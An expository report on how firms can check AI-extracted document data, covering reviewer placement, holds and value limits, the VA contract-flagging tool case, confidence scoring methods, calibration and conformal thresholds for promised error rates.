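If most of the damage happens when money moves or a contract ends, a firm could let extraction run freely and put its reviewers just before those steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provide a framework for this choice. They divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

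1. Acquiring information
2. Analysing it
3. Deciding what to do
4. Carrying out the decision

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that designers can automate the early stages heavily if the machine is reliable, but should be more cautious about automating decisions when a wrong one would have serious consequences. Extraction belongs mostly to the first two stages. Approving an invoice for payment is a decision, and sending the money carries it out.

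Checking all 10,000 of the firm's extracted values, at half a minute each, would take 5,000 minutes a day. Checking only the account number and the total just before payment would take about 600 minutes, if the total takes an extra 0.1 minutes once the invoice is open. An approver at that point may also have information that the extraction system lacked, such as whether the goods arrived.

Whoever approves the action may see only the extracted value. If a payment screen shows "Harbour Paper Ltd, £1,280" for a £1,200 invoice, the approver can judge whether the payment is reasonable given that figure, but not whether the figure is right. At Citigroup, adding approvers did not help because they all misunderstood the same display in the same way.

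Reviewing outputs only when an action needs approval also misses errors that prevent an action. If the system records a new invoice under an old invoice's number, the accounts software may discard the new one as a duplicate. Nobody is then asked to approve a payment, and the firm learns of the mistake when the supplier complains. Such a review also misses errors in the many fields that feed budgets and forecasts but never trigger an approval step.

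So whoever checks the extracted data before the firm acts on it has to see the source. The person approving a payment, for example, needs to see the part of the invoice that gives the total and account number. With this check in place, the firm can leave most fields unreviewed while they sit in a table, where it can easily correct them. The law also often treats preparing a decision differently from making it.

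### An AI tool that misread contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs had people review an AI tool's output before the final decision. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote the tool in March 2025 to find contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. A language model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could do without.

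The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica traced some errors to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers extracted from the page. The department could have looked up the correct values in public databases.

Lavingia said that staff later corrected the values and that no contract ended without human review. The department said that its employees reviewed each decision several times. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. ProPublica did not show that a misread value had caused any of these cancellations, so the later review may have caught the errors that mattered.

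For one contract, the model returned "not found" for every field and still marked the contract munchable, assuming that it covered administrative or support services. The contract actually paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. A reviewer could discover the error by opening the contract, but not from the extracted fields.

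Opening contracts takes time, which the department's staff had often lacked. On 21 February 2025, before Lavingia wrote the tool, officials were given under 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, clear them with senior managers and report on them, according to Bureaucracy Times. That is more than 95 an hour across the department. Staff generally followed the rules for terminating contracts, the inspector general found, as Heckman (2026) reported in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, but a termination that follows the rules could still end a contract the department needs.

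### Holds, staging, undo logs and limits

A firm can also lower c itself, by making its actions easier to reverse.

A hold delays an action for a set time after approval, so that anyone who spots a mistake can still cancel it. The firm could hold any payment to an account it has not paid before for two days, and send the account's last four digits to the supplier at an address already on file. Suppose this catches 90% of wrong account numbers, and each one caught takes 10 minutes to handle. The average loss from a wrong number that the reviewer misses falls from 3,000 minutes to 309, and the break-even error rate for checking the field rises from about 0.02% to about 0.2%. The firm would still need the reviewer at today's 2% error rate, but the hold would let it stop checking much sooner as the system improved.

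The Department of Veterans Affairs accidentally got some of the benefit of a hold. In February 2025, a senior health official identified more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. A contracting official could order staff to halt some terminations because they were still in progress, The Spokesman-Review reported.

Holds can also cause errors. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit began with a $280 payment that a sanctions screen had stopped, and the mistake happened when staff worked around the blockage. A firm that uses holds therefore needs a tested way to release stopped payments.

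Staging keeps new values away from other systems until the firm has looked at the whole batch, which is the only way to spot some errors. A reviewer might accept a value of $34 million on a single contract, but should be suspicious of the same value on about 1,100 contracts. Staging also gives the firm time to compare the batch with an independent source, as the Department of Veterans Affairs could have done with the public databases.

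An undo log records each value's source document, every change to it, and every payment or report that used it. If the firm finds that the system has been entering one supplier's subtotals as totals since March, the log shows which payments to correct. Without a log, a clerk has to search for them. The log reduces U, but it cannot restore what people outside the firm have already lost. Federal News Network (2025) reported that when the Department of Veterans Affairs reversed some cancellations of support contracts for its new health record system, many of the companies had already laid off staff. These cancellations also came before Lavingia's tool.

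Value limits block a payment above a set amount or send it for further approval. They work well against absurdly large amounts. Finextra reports that the $81 trillion payment would have failed because of its size even if nobody had noticed it. In another near miss at Citigroup, an employee pasted an account number into the amount field, creating a payment of about $6 billion, more than 1,000 times the intended amount (The Washington Times, 2025). The bank found the error on the next business day, but a limit based on the customer's usual payments could have stopped it at once.

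A limit would not catch a total of £1,280 in place of £1,200. It might not have stopped the Revlon payment either, since the amounts exactly matched what each lender was owed. Comparing the payment with the money received for it would have worked better, because Revlon had sent Citigroup only enough to cover the interest.

A small test payment can detect a wrong account number, which a limit on the payment amount will miss if the amount is normal. The firm sends £1 to a new account, waits for the supplier to confirm receipt, and only then sends the remaining £1,199. If the number is wrong and the supplier reports that nothing came, the firm has lost at most £1.

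## How a system estimates which fields are wrong

The firm can save time by checking only the riskiest invoice totals, but it has to know which ones they are. Software estimates each total's risk from signals such as the model's probabilities, the sharpness of the scan and whether the amounts add up. It often combines several of these signals into one confidence score per field.

### Measuring how well a score ranks fields

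Suppose the system gets two fields wrong on the Harbour Paper invoice. It enters £1,000, the price before tax, as the total, and it invents a purchase order number. The table lists the ten fields from the highest confidence score to the lowest. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the firm accepts the field in that row and every field above it.

| Field | Score | Value | Coverage | Selective risk |
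|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| Invoice number | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| Supplier name | 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| Invoice date | 0.96 | right | 40% | 0% |
| Invoice total | 0.95 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| Tax | 0.93 | right | 60% | 17% |
| Supplier's bank account number | 0.91 | right | 70% | 14% |
| Due date | 0.88 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| Spending category | 0.70 | right | 90% | 11% |
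| Purchase order number | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 20% |

The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight right values and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. All eight right values score above the wrong purchase order number, but only four score above the wrong total, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

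A risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. Here the firm could accept four fields without an error. If the two wrong values were ranked seventh and eighth, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the firm could accept six. A firm deciding how much to automate therefore needs the curve as well as the AUC.

### Signals from the model

A language model generates text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over an extracted value gives a confidence signal without running the model again. A low average can expose a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8. It is unlikely to expose the £1,000, because that number is printed clearly on the invoice and the model can copy it with a probability close to 1. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial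 Document Recognition* (2026) similarly points out that a model can assign a high probability to every token in an amount and still put the amount on the wrong side, as a debit instead of a credit or the reverse.

A system can also prompt the model to state its confidence in each value, say from 0 to 100. Models tend to give high numbers to right and wrong values alike. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two recent models on invoices and advertising orders for OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and found that the AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, got a higher AUC of 0.845 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on shop receipts. Because results vary this much, a firm has to test stated confidence on its own model and documents.

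Another method runs the same extraction several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and records how often the runs agree. It can detect only errors that vary from run to run. With five runs, many fields tie at full agreement, so a threshold has to accept or reject all of them together. In tests by Jin and colleagues, agreement across five runs had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.73, no better overall than stated confidence from a single run.

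### Signals from the document

Grounding tests whether a value appears in the document. Software converts the page image to text by optical character recognition (OCR) and searches the text for the value. An invented purchase order number will usually have no match. On receipts, Gurram found that values with a match were correct 35 percentage points more often than values without one. A short value, such as a quantity of "2", can match many places by chance, so Gurram divides the grounding score by the number of equally good matches.

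The search also finds the £1,000, since that amount is on the page. To catch values taken from the wrong part of a page, Jin and colleagues also compare each value's position with where the same field appeared in past documents of similar layout. This works poorly on the first invoice from a supplier with an unfamiliar layout.

Poor scan quality is a separate sign that a field may be wrong. OCR software outputs a confidence score for each word, and simple image measurements capture blur, contrast and print height. These signals help detect misread digits, but not a clearly printed number extracted into the wrong field.

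Rule checks test relations that should hold between fields. Harbour Paper's line items and tax add up to £1,200, so a total of £1,280 or £1,000 fails the check, although the check alone doesn't show which amount is wrong. Some identifiers, such as international bank account numbers, contain check digits that expose most miscopied numbers, but a number copied correctly from the wrong place will pass. In the data used by Jin and colleagues, rules added little to the other signals because the wrong values were well formed and the documents had no identifiers with check digits.

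### ExtractConf: two readings of the same invoice

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, a system that combines most of these signals. The same model reads each document twice, with prompts that should lead to different mistakes. The "Hunter" prompt requires a value for each field in turn, so the model may invent one for a field that the document leaves blank. The "Mapper" prompt has the model scan the whole document and list the values it finds, so it is less likely to invent values but more likely to miss inconspicuous fields. If Hunter returns a purchase order number and Mapper doesn't, the number is suspect. If they return different totals, at least one is wrong.

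ExtractConf computes 40 features for each field. They include:

- statistics on the token probabilities in both readings
- whether the two values agree
- how well each value matches the OCR text
- how sharp the image is at the place each reading used
- how far apart those places are
- the type of field

A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from fields with known answers how to turn these features into one score.

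Kumar ran the extraction with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on real invoices from DocILE, a public collection. Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields and tested it on another 267, of which about 71 were wrong.

| Score | AUC on the test fields |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier using token statistics | 0.880 |
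| Classifier using OCR evidence | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| ExtractConf, with all 40 features | 0.928 |

Comparing 0.705 with 0.928 overstates the benefit of combining signals, because the top three rows are raw scores that were not trained on labelled examples. A classifier trained on token statistics alone reached 0.880, so most of the improvement did not require the other signals. Adding Mapper raised the AUC by only 0.017, and with 71 wrong fields that gain could easily be due to chance.

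Kumar also reports that the top confidence band covers 80% of the fields and that 99.1% of its values were right. These figures cannot both be true of this test set, because only 73.4% of all values were right, and even a perfect ranking would reach only about 92% accuracy at 80% coverage. If the 99.1% is correct, the band must contain about 110 fields with one error, which is coverage of just over 40%. The reported area under the risk–coverage curve, 0.043, also looks doubtful. Lower is better, and a perfect ranking would score 0.039, but a ranking with an AUC of 0.928 is too far from perfect to come that close.

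To test the score on other documents, Kumar applied the same classifier, without retraining, to 828 fields from shop receipts. The AUC fell to 0.858, still well above that of the raw scores on invoices. Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company, and tested only GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

Jin and colleagues provide some reassurance on that point. They combined 34 signals from newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the same general way and got AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00. If the bank tolerated errors in 10% of accepted fields, it could accept 39% to 71% of fields using the combined score, compared with at most 7% using stated confidence or repeated sampling. Adding agreement with the second model raised the share accepted on real invoices to 49%. But the models got only 52% to 64% of fields right under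 the study's scoring, so the conditions were much harder than at the invented firm, where 98% of values are right before anyone checks.

### CONSTRUCT: scoring without access to the model

Many providers do not release token probabilities, and many firms have no labelled fields on which to train a classifier. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, designed a method called CONSTRUCT for such firms. It sends the document, the schema and the extracted record to a language model that acts as a verifier, in five separate calls:

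- One call asks for an argument that the record is wrong, then for a confidence score for the whole record.
- Two calls ask for a rating of every field, one from 0 to 100 and the other on a five-step scale from "certain" to "likely incorrect".
- Two calls ask for a list of suspect fields and then a rating of the record. A field on the list gets 0.1, and any other field gets 0.9.

A field's final score is the average of its four ratings. In one example, a message mentioned a "sex education seminar" and the extracting model entered "sex" as a person's sex. CONSTRUCT gave that field a score of 0.05.

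The score for a whole record depends partly on the harmonic mean of its field ratings, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. If nine fields have a rating of 0.95 and one has 0.05, their ordinary average is 0.86 but their harmonic mean is 0.34. The harmonic mean is therefore suitable when one wrong field makes the whole record wrong.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets: financial news, messages containing personal details, insurance claims and data tables. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, extracted the data, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini verified it. On the personal details, where each record had 56 fields, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of whole records, so a reviewer needed to know which fields to check. For every extracting model, CONSTRUCT ranked both fields and records better than the alternatives, which included average token probability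 (for whole records, where available) and a verifier that judged each field in a separate call. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls reduced the AUC by 3% to 6%, and adding more calls improved it by less than 1%.

Both authors work at Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring, and they wrote or corrected all four datasets themselves. Their comparison also favoured CONSTRUCT by telling its verifier to look for mistakes, while giving the rival verifiers a general-purpose prompt that asked them to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. Some of CONSTRUCT's lead may therefore come from better instructions rather than from combining five calls.

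### Why a good ranking is not enough

Scores are calibrated if they match the observed accuracy, so that about 95% of the values with a score of 0.95 are right. Scores can rank fields well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the Harbour Paper table would leave the AUC at 0.75, but fields with a score of 0.49 would then almost always be right. If the system instead gave each of the firm's 10,000 daily values a score of 0.98, the scores would be calibrated overall, since 2% of the values are wrong, but they would not help a reviewer choose which values to check.

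A firm needs only a good ranking to review the least certain tenth of its fields. It also needs calibrated probabilities if it applies Chow's rule and accepts an invoice total only when that total is at least 99.17% likely to be right.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Software sorts fields into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more fields. ExtractConf had a calibration error of 0.199 on invoices despite its AUC of 0.928. Kumar used a separate set of labelled fields to convert each score into the accuracy observed at that level, which cut the calibration error to 0.034 and left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.926. A similar correction cut the error on receipts from 0.237 to 0.025, but it required receipts with known answers.

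An average over all fields can hide calibration errors, because scores that are too low for dates could cancel out scores that are too high for bank account numbers in the same band. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore recommends measuring calibration separately for each type of document and for fields of different importance. It also recommends the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one.

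On unfamiliar types of document, a score can become much worse at separating correct fields from wrong ones, and its calibration can also get much worse. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a score on invoices and other business documents. On new documents of the same kinds, its AUC was 0.94 and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.61 and 0.19 on shareholding notices, and 0.78 and 0.35 on registration forms for foreign agents.

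VERDICT gives a second score for whether it has highlighted the right place on the page, because a value can be right even if the location is wrong. About 120 labelled fields from each new type of document raised the AUC of this location score from 0.64 to 0.91 on the notices and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the forms. A high AUC can be misleading on its own. One version of the system had a location-score AUC of 0.98 on the notices, but it found the right location for only 2% of fields and gave nearly all fields low scores, so a firm could have accepted only about 1% of them.

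### Errors that a model repeats

If an invoice's layout leads a model to mistake the subtotal for the total, five runs may all return the same wrong total, £1,000, with 100% agreement. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer as the first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a detector based on agreement had an AUC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46, worse than chance, on self-consistent ones.

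Step-by-step reasoning may make wrong answers harder to detect. Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. In the smaller model, high token probabilities predicted right answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with it on. The experiments did not test data extraction from documents, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

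A signal from a different source is more likely to expose a repeated error. Adding the subtotal and tax shows that the £1,000 is wrong, however often the model returns it. A second model may also help, preferably one from another developer. While building a benchmark, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found that systems of the same family share mistakes. Their benchmark is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to the one by Ferguson and colleagues.

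### Values that were never extracted

A system can give a confidence score only to fields that appear in its output. When the schema has a fixed slot for each field, this includes fields left empty. CONSTRUCT, for example, gave an empty company field a score of 0.05 because the text named a company, Crestview. But the prompt used by Jin and colleagues told the models to leave out any field they did not find on the page, so a field they overlooked got no score.

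Omissions are harder to detect in lists, because the schema does not fix how many records there should be. Suppose an invoice has 300 line items and the system stops after 200. The 200 extracted lines may all be correct and have high scores. Selective risk would then be zero, because it counts only the values the system returned, and reviewers would not see the 100 missing lines in their queue.

Long documents often cause this kind of error. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 88% on documents of up to ten pages to 28% on those of more than 50. The drop on long documents came mostly from systems leaving out whole records rather than misreading them. Software built to work through a document in stages can avoid much of this drop. The best system scored 94% on the long documents, though LlamaIndex, the company that ran the benchmark, also makes that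 system.

Missing records also tend to cluster. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), 24 of the 29 missing records for one class of compounds came from a single paper, mostly because the system skipped five compounds. The system in *HUGO-CS* (2026), which collects data on a metal-coating process, found 86% of the experiments in a test set of 20 articles. Many of the experiments it missed had results only in figures, which the text-based system never received, so no score computed from the text could have revealed what the figures contained.

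A second model is better at finding wrong entries than missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave older Qwen models lists of words with planted mistakes. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest caught 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already complete.

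Repetition within a document can also hide an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that 32% of recorded facts appeared more than once. If a fact is missing from the section where it belongs, a checker may find it elsewhere and report no problem.

Totals and counts printed in the document are a more dependable guide to errors than the system's confidence scores. If the extracted line items add up to less than the subtotal on the invoice, the system has probably dropped or misread a line, even if every line it returned has a score of 0.99.

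## Setting a threshold that keeps a promised error rate

Once every field has a confidence score, the firm has to choose the threshold above which it accepts fields without review. One approach is to promise a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, and accept as many fields as that limit allows. To find the threshold, the firm needs a calibration set, a sample of past fields whose correct values it knows. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because this method uses them only to rank the fields.

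### The add-one rule

The simplest method is to lower the threshold until the error rate in the calibration set reaches the target. The add-one rule is slightly more cautious. It counts one extra accepted field and assumes that this field is wrong:

(1 + wrong fields accepted) / (1 + fields accepted) ≤ target

The firm uses the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition, or reviews everything if none does. Here is the calculation for ten invented fields and a target of 25%.

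| Score | Value | Error rate down to this row | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.98 | right | 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.97 | right | 0% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.95 | right | 0% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.93 | right | 0% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 17% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.86 | right | 14% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 0.81 | right | 12.5% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 22% | 3/10 = 30% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 30% | 4/11 = 36% |

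The lowest threshold that meets the target is 0.81, so the firm accepts eight of the ten fields. Without the extra error it would have accepted nine. A real calibration set has to be much larger, since a 1% target requires at least 99 accepted fields even if none of them is wrong.

The rule is meant to keep the error rate at or below the target on average, provided that future fields and calibration fields are as alike as if drawn at random from the same pool. The standard proof also assumes that raising the threshold never makes the error measure worse, but in the table, raising it from 0.81 to 0.90 increases the error rate from 12.5% to 17%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves that the average guarantee still holds if the firm adds a margin, which depends on how much the chosen threshold changes when one calibration example is removed. In a test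 on photographs with 1,000 calibration images, the margin was only 0.6 percentage points. It should usually be small if the score ranks cases well.

### Three problems on real receipts

Gurram tested the add-one rule on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the OCR text of 800 shop receipts, without seeing the images. Only 49.0% of the extracted values were right. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the error rate on the other. The main target was a 10% error rate.

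The first problem was that the rule treats every field as separate evidence, but fields on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together. Across three collections of documents, Gurram estimates that this clustering reduced the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 1.84 to 2.45, so 1,000 fields provided roughly as much evidence as 500 independent ones. On an earlier batch of 6,901 receipt fields, the average error rate was 10.5%, just over the 10% target, but half the splits exceeded the target. With separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average rose to 12.2% and 78% of splits exceeded the target.

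If a firm trains its score and sets its threshold on the same fields, the threshold ends up too low, because the score looks more accurate on those fields than it will on new documents. When Gurram did this with a score made of many small decision trees, the system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of splits. Using separate receipts for the two steps cut the error rate to 9.2%, but the share of fields accepted also fell, to 26.6%. The problem barely appeared with a simpler score that had five parameters, so a firm might run into it only after moving to a more powerful score.

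Tied scores are a separate problem because a threshold has to accept or reject them together, which can leave a firm with almost nothing it can safely accept. In one of Gurram's runs, a software fault skipped a check of whether the source text supported each value and recorded a zero for every field. The number of distinct scores fell from 1,702 to 257, with 221 fields tied at one high score and 183 at another. The smallest group the method could consider accepting contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong. Gurram confirmed the cause by blanking the same signal in intact data, which reduced the share of fields the system could accept under a strict guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%.

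### From "right on average" to "probably right"

After Gurram separated training from threshold-setting and restored the missing signal, the add-one rule accepted 31.8% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%. But the error rate was still above 10% in 19 of the 40 splits. The rule controls the average error rate over many possible calibration sets, so a firm, which has only one set, can still end up above 10%.

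Brom and Weigang (2026) explain in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* why such a promise fails about half the time. To accept as many fields as possible, the firm lowers the threshold until the estimated error rate reaches the target. The true rate is then close to the target and about as likely to be above it as below. They tested a similar rule, without the extra error, on models that sort short user requests into categories. Where the target was strict enough to matter, the promise failed with 39% to 53% of calibration sets.

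*Learn then Test* (2021) limits this risk by testing each threshold statistically. Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold would accept 100 calibration fields. The add-one rule allows up to 9 errors, since 10/101 is just under 10%. But if the true error rate were 10%, the firm would see 9 errors or fewer about 45% of the time, so 9 errors is weak evidence that the threshold is safe. It would see 6 or fewer about 12% of the time and 5 or fewer about 6%, so a firm that wants to be 90% sure of keeping its promise can allow no more than 5.

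Testing many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method has to allow for this. One way is to start with the strictest threshold, test progressively looser ones and stop at the first failure.

The 90% describes the procedure for choosing a threshold. If 100 firms each followed it with their own random calibration set, about 90 or more would get a threshold that met the promised error rate, but none would know for certain whether it had. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), guarantees of this kind do not depend on the quality of the underlying model. A firm with a poor model or a poor score has to review more fields.

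Gurram compared several levels of guarantee on the receipts, all with a 10% target:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits above 10%, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average, with the decision-tree score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 |
| Right on average, with the simpler score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 |
| Right with 90% probability, if field errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 |
| The same, with an approximate correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
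| Right with 90% probability, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

The drop in coverage from 31.8% to 17.1% overstates the effect of the stronger guarantee, because the last three rows also use the simpler score. With that score throughout, coverage falls by only about four points, from 21.2% to 17.1%.

Receipts arrive as whole documents, and only the last row's assumption matches this. With about 400 receipts for calibration, that version accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 splits and about 11% of fields in the others. Gurram also trained the score on the same receipts that were used to set the threshold. Using separate receipts for the two steps left too few for each, and coverage fell to 0.6%.

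The last row also uses a different error rate, the average of each receipt's error rate among its accepted fields. A receipt with two accepted fields therefore counts as much as one with 20. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends weighting documents equally so that those with many fields do not dominate the result. A firm that wants to know how many wrong values enter its accounts still needs the ordinary error rate per field.

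These receipts were a hard test. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of cases that any method must send to review:

(overall error rate − target) / (1 − target)

Because 51% of the values in Gurram's fields were wrong, even a perfect confidence score could have accepted only about 54% of the fields while keeping the error rate among them to the 10% target. The other 46% would still have needed review. The 31.8% actually accepted is therefore closer to the best possible result than it first appears.

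Gurram, the study's only author, works at the company Zasti AI and has released the method as open-source software. All 40 splits reuse the same 800 receipts, so they measure how stable the results are within this collection but not how well those results carry over to other documents.

### What human checkers found

The error rates in the table come from software that compared each extracted value with a stored answer. As a check, three people independently judged 149 fields that the system had accepted under the average guarantee. They found 2 errors, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%. The software had measured an error rate of about 9.7%.

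Gurram attributes the difference to the software's strictness. The annotators judged that 21% of the values it had flagged as errors were correct, and found no errors that it had missed. But removing 21% of the errors would lower the rate only to about 7.7%, or 11 errors in 149 fields, so most of the gap needs another explanation. False alarms may be more common among accepted fields, because a correct value that the software marks as wrong will often have a high score.

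Mistakes in the calibration answers can also make a threshold too lax. Jin and colleagues suggest that banks can use their large archives of approved documents as a source of correct answers. But if a reviewer approved a wrong total and the system makes the same mistake, the bank will count it as correct and overestimate the system's accuracy.

### Other documents and models

Gurram repeated the tests on two collections of forms and with two other models. The average error rate stayed under 10% in every case, but coverage varied widely.

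| Documents | Model | Values right | Coverage, right on average | Coverage, right with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 receipts | Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.0% | 31.8% | 17.1% |
| 175 forms | Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.6% | 49.1% | 28.0% |
| 42 German forms | Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.1% | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| 400 receipts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 0.5% at most |
| 398 receipts | Qwen2.5-14B | 53.4% | 14.9% | 0.5% at most |

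The rows do not all use the same score or field grouping, so small differences between them mean little. The German forms had the highest accuracy, but there were too few of them to support a strong guarantee, and the system could accept nothing in 33 of the 40 splits.

Haiku got a larger share of its values right than Sonnet, but the system could accept only about half as many values from Haiku. Haiku's stated confidence was much worse at separating right values from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.845 for Sonnet. Haiku also used only 13 different confidence levels, so many fields were tied. A firm choosing an extraction model should therefore compare how many fields it could accept from each model at its target error rate, as well as how many each model gets right.

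In the average-guarantee tests, the error rate exceeded 10% in 38% of Haiku's splits and 47% of Qwen's. Gurram had fixed the method before running these tests, so the results are not a product of tuning.

### What an average can hide

The firm can keep its promised error rate of 1% and still send one payment in ten to the wrong account. If it accepts all 10,000 of a day's fields, that rate allows 100 errors, and all 100 could be in bank account numbers.

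Reliable fields can also offset doubtful ones in an average. If 9,000 fields have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 1,000 have a rate of 9%, the overall rate is just under 1%. The firm could accept every field without review and still meet a 1% target. But checking invoice totals is worthwhile when their error rate is above about 1.06%, so any totals in the doubtful group should go to a reviewer.

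This happens in real systems. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested a detector of AI-generated images with a single threshold and a 20% target. Fakes made up at most 2% of the images the detector accepted as real for some image generators, but 23% to 30% for others.

A firm can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each group of fields, such as one for totals and another for account numbers. Each group then needs its own calibration fields. If the firm makes ten independent promises with 90% confidence each, the chance that it keeps all ten could be as low as 35%. To be 90% sure of keeping them all, it can test each one at 99% confidence, which requires more evidence or lower coverage.

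*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured that tradeoff on multiple-choice science questions. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% target in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds with a joint guarantee kept the error rate within the target in all 500 trials for two of the three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 and 37 percentage points.

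Gurram tried setting separate thresholds for groups of receipt fields, divided by how well the system could locate their values in the source text. This raised coverage under the average guarantee from 12.8% to 21.2% with the simpler score, but with the decision-tree score it reduced coverage slightly and pushed the error rate over the target, to 10.3%. The decision-tree score already took the location evidence into account, so dividing the fields only left less data for each threshold. A firm that has to protect account numbers would still need a separate threshold for them, even if its overall coverage fell.

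### When the documents change

These guarantees apply only while new documents resemble the calibration set. If the firm sets its threshold in March and takes over another company's suppliers in June, it can no longer rely on the March guarantee.

Zhou and Wang isolated this effect with simulated data. When they mixed all the groups in both calibration and testing, thresholds with a 90% guarantee exceeded their target error rates in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on three others, this rose to as much as 30% of trials. Using the strictest of the three calibration groups' thresholds largely fixed the problem, but cut coverage from 62% to 2% at a 10% target.

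Brom and Weigang found something similar with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options listed by the user. They set a threshold in English that was meant to keep accuracy at 95% or more, then applied it to the same task in 51 other language versions. Accuracy reached 95% in only eight of them. Ordinary typing mistakes were also enough to push accuracy below the promised level when the threshold had been set on clean text.

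Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another and missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong, so any threshold that met the target would have sent at least a third of them to review. A firm that receives a new type of document should therefore measure the system's overall error rate on it before setting a threshold, and keep auditing accepted fields afterwards.

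### Choosing a stricter target

A 10% target would be useless to the invoice firm because its system gets only 2% of values wrong, so it could meet the target by accepting everything. It needs a target of about 1% for invoice totals and about 0.02% for bank account numbers. Below those error rates, checking costs more than it saves.

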